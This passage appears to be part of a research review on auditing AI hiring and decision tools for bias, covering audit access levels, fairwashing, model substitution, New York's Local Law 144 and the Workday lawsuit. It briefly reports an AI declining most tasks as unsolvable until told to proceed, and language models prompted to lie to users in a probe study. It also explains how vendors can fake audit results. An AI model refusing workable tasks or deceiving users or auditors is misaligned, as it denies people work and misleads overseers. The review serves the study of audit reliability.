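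The stereotypes returned when Bouchouchi and colleagues asked for a description in the style of the 1950s. That is practically a request for stereotypes, so the result is little evidence about ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks provide stronger evidence that fairness can fail, because an employer might really add a company description. But they did not establish that a model's internals predict the failure. In an exploratory analysis, models with more internal components related to race or gender seemed to become more biased, but the sample was small. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

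Earlier studies also disagree about how internal bias relates to biased decisions, according to the review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). The two can even point in opposite directions. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that internally associated florists and nurses with women but often answered "male" when a picture left the person's sex unclear. The paper also notes that some systems use a model's internal representations directly instead of its answers. In such a system, an association could affect people even if the model's answers were fair.

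Where people do rely on the answers, a suppressed association is best treated as a possible warning sign, because the model does not yet respond differently. How useful it is to an auditor depends on whether it predicts such a difference. Researchers could check this by taking many models that pass the same paired test and measuring how strongly each reacts to steering no larger than the effect of a real name. They could then add company details, change the system prompt or retrain the models for an unrelated task, and see whether the more sensitive models develop larger gaps in their answers.

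The predictions would also have to beat those of a black-box auditor who spent the same effort on more varied prompts. This is demanding, since the best black-box tools outperformed the white-box ones in AuditBench, although the agent there did not know which behaviour to look for. None of these studies has run such a test. Researchers could run one now on open models, but they would need the developer's cooperation to test closed ones.

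## How much access an audit needs, and how an audit can be deceived

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the internals of a closed model, and researchers disagree about how much this limits an audit. The effect depends partly on what the auditor wants to find out and partly on whether the company answers the auditor's questions honestly.

### Whether questions and answers are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the inputs a language model might receive, so they have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a failure that only unusual wording brings out. Many products also pass a model's answers through a filter, and someone who sees only the final output can't test the model and the filter separately. Even an auditor who finds a bias with black-box access can't tell the developer much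 about how to remove it.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of trying them one at a time. White-box access could also provide evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. A thousand conversations without pandering don't rule it out in the next one. But if nothing in the model's activations distinguished users who had revealed conservative views from users who had revealed liberal ones, the model could hardly treat them differently. In practice, capable models will seldom pass this test, because they pick up such information from almost any text, as Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model did from applicants' names.

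Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material from outside the model. An auditor who learned that the people who supplied a model's training examples came from a narrow group, for instance, would know which social biases to test for. The developer's own test results would show what has not been tested yet.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might ask to see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Developers can produce very different models from the same data or the same architecture, so only the trained model shows how a system treats people. Cen and Alur regard black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model, as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

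They think it also has advantages. It exposes neither weights nor training data, so companies have less reason to refuse. Auditors can test the system on invented cases before it is used on real ones, and can reuse the same test after the developer redesigns the model. They can also ask a model the same kind of question thousands of times, whereas human recruiters would know they were being audited and could misreport whom they would hire. Cen and Alur write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is too strong, since a company can alter the answers before the auditor sees them, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as a problem for future work.

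The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law. They differ mainly over what auditors should insist on. Companies also have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues point out that when Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code.

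How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule allows a gap of at most 0.05 between men's and women's selection rates, and an audit of 100 men and 100 women finds a gap of 0.08. If the tool selects about half of all applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.22, which is compatible with both compliance and a serious breach. The company therefore passes if the auditor has to prove a breach, but fails if it has to prove compliance itself. Cen and Alur observe that a company has little reason to share information when it benefits from doubt, and a strong reason to share it when it has to prove its case.

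### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured some of these trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. Cen also co-wrote the defence of black-box access. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns an audit task from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

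At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. At the next level, it also received the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
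| What the probe had to do | Estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions | Tell whether the developer had returned the model's response to a different input | Tell whether a reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
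| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | More access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness gap, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The benefit of computing power may come more from the experiment's design, since the probe had to learn from 1,155 other models how to estimate a gap, whereas an ordinary auditor can subtract one average from the other.

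Access mattered far more for detecting falsified responses. In this task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

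When the probe saw only the final prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" carries no trace of the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose. With all of these included, the average was still only about 0.69.

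In the task about lies, a system prompt told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, it reached an average AUROC of 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised this to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, it reached 0.92.

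Results varied widely between models around these averages. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used the text alone. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

With full access and all the transcripts, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on to an average of 0.67 on other kinds. It did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral when the lie involved a model under pressure picking a different answer from the one it would normally give. Extra transcripts usually made the probe slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for hidden bias should expect a similar problem, since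 a detector trained on planted biases may not recognise natural ones.

The study by Goyal and colleagues does not establish how much access a fairness audit of a language model needs. Its fairness and falsification results come from classifiers that take five numbers as input and were trained on synthetic data. Its lie detection results come from language models but concern a different problem. The study also did not vary access to training data, and that access probably decided the 2025 auditing game.

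### Fewer queries, and no weights

If queries matter most for measuring a fairness gap, their cost and number can determine whether an outsider can do an audit. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers.

Their method trains two small stand-in models to roughly reproduce the answers the auditor has already received. One is trained to show the largest gap between groups that those answers allow, and the other the smallest. The auditor then sends the real model the examples on which the two stand-ins disagree most, retrains both on the new answers and repeats the process. The audit ends when the largest and smallest plausible gaps are close together.

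Hartmann and colleagues measured the gap as a difference in AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones within each group. On a hate speech detector, they needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 when they sampled evenly across groups. But they had deliberately given this detector a large bias.

In a more realistic test, where GPT-4.1-mini matched biographies to professions, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The saving was much smaller for an error below 0.05 (148 queries instead of 212), but that target was too loose to be useful here. The model's true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported no gap would have met it.

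The method needs fewer queries, but the auditor must still have a large pool of examples, about 50,000 in each test, with the correct answer and the person's group already recorded. A council could build such a pool from its own records, but an outsider might find this harder than paying for extra queries.

An auditor can also search for a bias without knowing which group it affects. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether a language model needs the audited model's weights to do this. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained small neural networks to predict death within a month. For one network, they used training data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. This network estimated these women's odds of death at about a fifth of the estimate from a network trained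 on correct data. A hospital that relied on it could badly underestimate how ill they were.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then looked for groups whose predicted risk seemed wrong. It could run calculations using either the network's weights or only its predictions. It found the women farmers in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. In six runs on the unbiased network, it raised one false alarm, when it had the weights. AuditBench also found that its best tools worked without weights.

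The instructions also affected how often Astra declined a task. When it had no calculator and only a one-sentence system prompt, it declined 17 of 21 tasks, mostly because it considered them impossible to solve exactly. After Liu and Yang told it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none. A simple search program also found the biased group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed the program knowing what kind of group to look for, an advantage Astra didn't have.

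The result is encouraging for outsiders, but the biased network had only 11 inputs and 209 weights. An auditor can search most combinations of age, sex and occupation but not every possible care note, which is the difficulty Casper and colleagues raise. Repairing the biased network also required access to its weights, and Astra was worse at repairing the network than at finding the bias.

### Fairwashing

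These methods depend on the auditor seeing the system's real answers. Fairwashing means making a biased system look fair to an auditor. A company can do this by handing over an unrepresentative sample of its data, giving innocent explanations for biased decisions, or having the system answer an auditor differently from everyone else.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from advertising. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used when they searched its public ad library for scams. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the platform looked cleaner to the regulators than it was. A vendor that knew which login belonged to an auditor could do something similar with a language model.

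Faking a fairness gap takes few changes. If the company knows which queries belong to the audit, the minimum is

answers to change = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries for the smaller group

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the rule permits a gap of 0.05. The company has to change (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 10 answers. It tells the auditor that the tool shortlisted 55 women, and continues to treat real applicants as before. To hide an excess of 0.01 in an audit with 200 queries for each group, it has to change only two answers. Audits that save queries are therefore easier to fake.

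An auditor can include some check queries whose true answers they already know, for example because they sent the same ones earlier as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

where *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of changed answers, *k* the number of check queries, and *q* the probability that the company fails to recognise a check query. Take 400 queries, 20 of them checks that the company can't recognise. If it changes two answers, the auditor has about a 10% chance of noticing. If it changes 40 to hide an excess of 0.20, the chance is about 88%. Check queries thus catch large frauds much more reliably than small ones.

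Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The company has to answer all of them. The auditor then retrieves only some of the answers using private information retrieval, an encryption method that keeps the company from learning which ones. The company therefore has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. With ten times as many questions, hiding the same gap across the whole set takes about ten times as many changes. An extended version of the encryption can also prevent the company from altering its answers once the audit has begun.

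The method needs a regulator that can make the company take part. It also still needs check queries, because a company could answer the entire set with a fairer model than the one it sells. Check queries are harder to use when a language model writes text, since the same model may word its answer differently each time.

### Many auditors instead of one

Another defence is to spread the audit across many accounts, so that the company can't tell the audit's queries from ordinary use. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) describes an audit designed for organisations such as hospitals, employers and civil-society groups, though groups of ordinary users could also take part. Each participant sends its own cases to the model and shares only four totals: how many cases came from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision.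 A hospital can therefore contribute without revealing any patient's record.

The participants add up their totals before they calculate the gap. Averaging their separate estimates would be less accurate, because one hospital may see few members of one group and another may see unusually ill patients. In simulations with very different participants, many of the separate estimates showed a gap in the wrong direction.

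But sharing only totals creates a new way to fairwash. A participant that secretly works for the model's provider can invent its totals, and nobody can check them against the original cases. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest participants who tested whether Llama 3.1 8B assigned occupations equally to men and women. One dishonest participant made the model appear fair in every run when the true gap was 6 points, but in only 5% of runs when it was 27 points. Two dishonest participants made it appear fair in every run, even with the 27-point gap.

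To prevent this, each participant compares everyone's new totals with the same participant's earlier ones. An honest hospital draws all its cases from the same records, so its rates stay fairly steady. A dishonest participant has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out what the others report. If *S* is the number of standard deviations by which a new report departs from the earlier ones, the report receives the weight

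1 / (1 + S)²

A report that departs by three standard deviations gets one sixteenth of its normal weight. Comparing participants with one another would be less fair, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would look suspicious.

Across runs with 1 to 19 dishonest participants, this defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 97% to 3%. The models with 15-point and 27-point gaps never passed as fair, even when almost half of the participants were dishonest. The attack still succeeded in 9% of runs with the 6-point gap. The defence would not flag a participant who invented false figures at the start and kept to them. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an attacker could no longer respond to the honest reports, which should limit the damage but not eliminate it.

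The experiments used stored answers and simulated participants, so they don't show whether real hospitals and employers would cooperate. They also measured only differences in outcomes. In the 27-point case, the model classified 30% of women and 3% of men in healthcare as nurses, which may partly reflect how many of each group really were nurses. Pooling the totals gives a more precise estimate of the gap but doesn't explain its cause.

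### Auditing a different model from the one in use

An audit can also fail if the auditor tests a different model from the one the public uses. A provider may advertise one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that this can happen without any wish to deceive an auditor, for example when a busy service sends requests to another version. A provider that wants to hide the switch could recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix the two models' answers.

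Substituting even a closely related model can affect a bias audit. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, one Llama model favoured Black names and another had no clear gap. If a vendor switched between them, an audit of either one would give a misleading picture of how some applicants were treated.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect partial substitution from the text alone. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor therefore adjusts for this shift and counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some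 of the text.

The researchers tested this on services that offer two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. For each of the 26 ordinary honest services, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. To simulate cheating, the researchers mixed in answers from other models. The table shows how often they caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with another model.

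| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

The method detects models from other companies very well but can miss the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own service, answered a quarter of the requests, the method caught it only 7% of the time, even with longer answers. A vendor that has not upgraded every server might therefore go unnoticed.

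The method also requires the weights of the advertised model, so an auditor could not use it to find out which OpenAI model writes Newcastle's care summaries, although OpenAI could. Without OpenAI's help, the auditor could repeat the paired test every few weeks. A sudden change in the gap would be a reason to ask the vendor whether it had switched models, but would not prove that it had.

### Testing a secret model without taking a copy

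A developer can give auditors white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box access", in which auditors could send instructions for examining or retraining a model, and the developer would run them on its own servers and return the results. Alternatively, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Such a service is hard to design because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

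Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that this need not be riskier than employing staff, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

These arrangements protect the developer's secrets, but the auditor still has to trust that the developer has loaded the right model and returned the true results. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can reduce the need for trust by letting the developer prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. The developer could commit to one set of weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular answer. If it had to do this for customers as well as auditors, it could not secretly use a fairer model for the audit.

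Godinot and colleagues review several systems of this kind. One proves that a company followed a fair procedure when it trained a decision tree, a much simpler program than a language model. Another lets outsiders check an audit without seeing the model or its data, and a third issues fairness certificates while a system is in use. All need the company's cooperation, and the calculations can take a lot of computing power. An alternative is secure hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

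A valid proof also covers only the part of the product it describes. If OpenAI proved which model had produced a Newcastle care summary, the proof would not cover Beam's prompt or the council's template.

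## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and to publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

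### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion by using machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. It covers every stage of screening, but only for people who have applied for a particular job. An employer that uses the same software to search a résumé database for people to invite to apply doesn't need an audit.

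DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, if a tool's score counts for 40% of the decision about whom to interview, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test count for 30% each, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer drops the test and raises the recruiter's rating to 60%, the law no longer applies, even though the tool and its weight haven't changed.

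A language model that scores, ranks or tags applicants, or recommends whom to interview, produces the kinds of output that the rule lists, although the definitions don't mention language models. The yes-or-no phone screen that Gao and colleagues gave to fourteen models would probably fall under the law if a New York employer relied on the answers.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that only writes a prose summary of each résumé. The rule exempts tools that translate or transcribe text, and a summary is neither a transcript nor a score. An employer could reasonably argue that such a tool needs no audit. Yet what the model leaves out heavily affects the judgement of a recruiter who reads only the summaries. Rickman found that Gemma left out more of women's health needs than men's when it summarised care notes.

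### What the auditor has to calculate

The employer must make sure that an audit takes place. The vendor doesn't have to, though it can commission an audit for its customers to use. *Null Compliance* explains that the city has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, so the company that needs the audit can choose its own auditor.

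For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial or ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

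Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in their paper *Local Law 144* that an impact ratio based on the median score can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11.

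The rule also doesn't require a margin of error. In one of DCWP's examples, 25% of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. One more Asian woman above the median would raise it to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some unreliable figures but can also leave disparities affecting small groups unreported.

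Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants. They may use test data, such as invented résumés, only if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, and DCWP has not defined that term. An employer with enough records therefore can't meet its obligation with a paired test alone. Real records reflect the whole product, including the vendor's prompt. But differences in applicants' qualifications, which a paired test controls for, can create or hide a gap between groups.

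### Publication and penalties

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. It must also state when it began using the tool and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

At least ten business days before using the tool on applicants who live in the city, an employer must notify them and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

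The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The penalties are for failing to carry out or publish an audit, or to notify applicants, and there is no penalty for a bad audit result.

US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after an audit. It adds that other laws still prohibit discrimination, and that the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, takes discrimination complaints.

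### What the law leaves out

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It omits disability, pregnancy and age, and age is central to the lawsuit against the hiring-software vendor Workday. Almost all the published audits examined in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered only the groups that the law requires. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also lists a lack of demographic inclusiveness among the law's problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who wrote it, work for Eticas, which developed software to automate these audits.

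The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool identifies good candidates. A tool that selected people at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1.00.

The law gives the auditor no right of access to the vendor's model. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor should access the algorithm, or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. For the required calculations, an auditor needs only a table of each applicant's sex, race and result. This is a narrow form of outside-the-box access, which lets the auditor measure a gap between groups but not trace its cause. It doesn't include even black-box access, because the auditor never has to submit a résumé to the tool.

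Even this table can be hard to get. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty obtaining the data they needed. They recommend that future laws consider wider access, such as the "de facto white-box access" that Casper and colleagues propose. More access to the model would not by itself solve the problem of selective data, because DCWP allows an employer to limit the records to a particular period or region as long as the summary explains why.

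### How pooled and missing data can mislead

Several employers that use the same tool can combine their records in one audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose employer A is much larger than employer B and treats men and women equally, while B does not.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
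|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 270 of 900 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.25 |
| Both together | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.90 |

Employer B can lawfully publish the combined ratio of 0.90, even though it selects men four times as often as women. At these selection rates, the combined ratio would fall below 0.8 only if B supplied more than a fifth of the applicants.

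Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between groups that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects half of its 900 male and 100 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 100 male and 900 female applicants. Each has an impact ratio of 1.00. Together they select 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.30.

Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rule may well permit this, but an applicant who reads one of these reports can't learn how that employer's use of the tool affects different groups.

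Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group. If *x* applicants are unknown, the limits are

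lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

where "selected" and "applicants" count only the people known to belong to the group. In another of DCWP's examples, an employer selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. A further 250 people are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool had selected none of them, to 1.27, if it had selected them all.

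With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the applicants with unknown demographics are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Employers can't fill the gaps by estimating race from names, because DCWP doesn't allow inferred data in these audits.

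### How many employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other parts of the job market.

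These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which of the other employers used a tool the law covers. The paper calls this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, but much of it may fall outside the law, so the 2% is not a compliance rate either. It is still low enough to suggest that the law reveals little about how large companies hire.

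The two studies' audit results are closer than they look. *Null Compliance* counted 9 impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, and a full audit has 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were for race or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone.

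Some of the audits could not have revealed any bias. One used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Many auditors also departed from the rule's definition of the impact ratio, which compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Under that definition no ratio can be above 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that was. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

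### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they checked the same companies.

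Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Nobody has ruled on whether the 17 were actual violations, but the comparison is still strong evidence that DCWP's checks were weak, because both teams examined the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

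The city took the names of the 32 companies from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had published an audit. The comparison therefore can't show how many employers used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

### Why compliance is hard to establish

*Null Compliance* attributes much of the problem to employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them. Two employers can use the same model and reach different conclusions by describing its role in their decisions differently. The paper suggests that the law should cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it.

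Enforcement also relies mostly on complaints, but an applicant who receives no notice may never learn that a tool was used. People who do want to complain may not reach the right agency. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

*Null Compliance* attributes this reliance on complaints to the law, which it interprets as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempted it.

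Lawyers may also advise employers not to publish their audits, because a low impact ratio could help somebody sue for discrimination, and such a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation, but employers don't suppress every unfavourable audit, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained a ratio below 0.8.

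### The city's response and changes in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documentation, which could let city investigators see more than the law guarantees to auditors.

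But DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The audit requirements appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's main page on the law, still directed employers to the 2021 law and the existing rule. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the page for the rule itself, showed no amendment in July. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a city department to study how automated tools affect the hiring and work of municipal employees, but doesn't change what private employers have to do.

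The larger change in 2026 is at the agency that enforces the law. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in the year. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which the law firm WilmerHale wrote for its business clients, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

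A larger staff should make it easier for DCWP to check the audits employers publish. To find employers that use a covered tool but publish nothing, DCWP would also have to start looking for violations without waiting for complaints, which it declined to do before Levine took over.

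## The Workday lawsuit and evidence obtained by legal compulsion

A lawsuit can produce evidence that New York's published audits leave out. During discovery, a stage before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can order a company to comply. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, shows how much job applicants can get this way from a company that sells screening software.

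### A vendor as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every application failed. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley had little evidence at first, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He pointed to the number of rejections for jobs he considered himself qualified for, and to rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying. Applicants usually can't see much more than that. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible from this evidence that Workday's software was automatically rejecting him for some reason other than his qualifications. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact,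 which means that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

Mobley also needed a legal basis for holding Workday responsible for decisions about jobs at other companies. Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent of its customers, because the customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley in a brief (EEOC, 2024).

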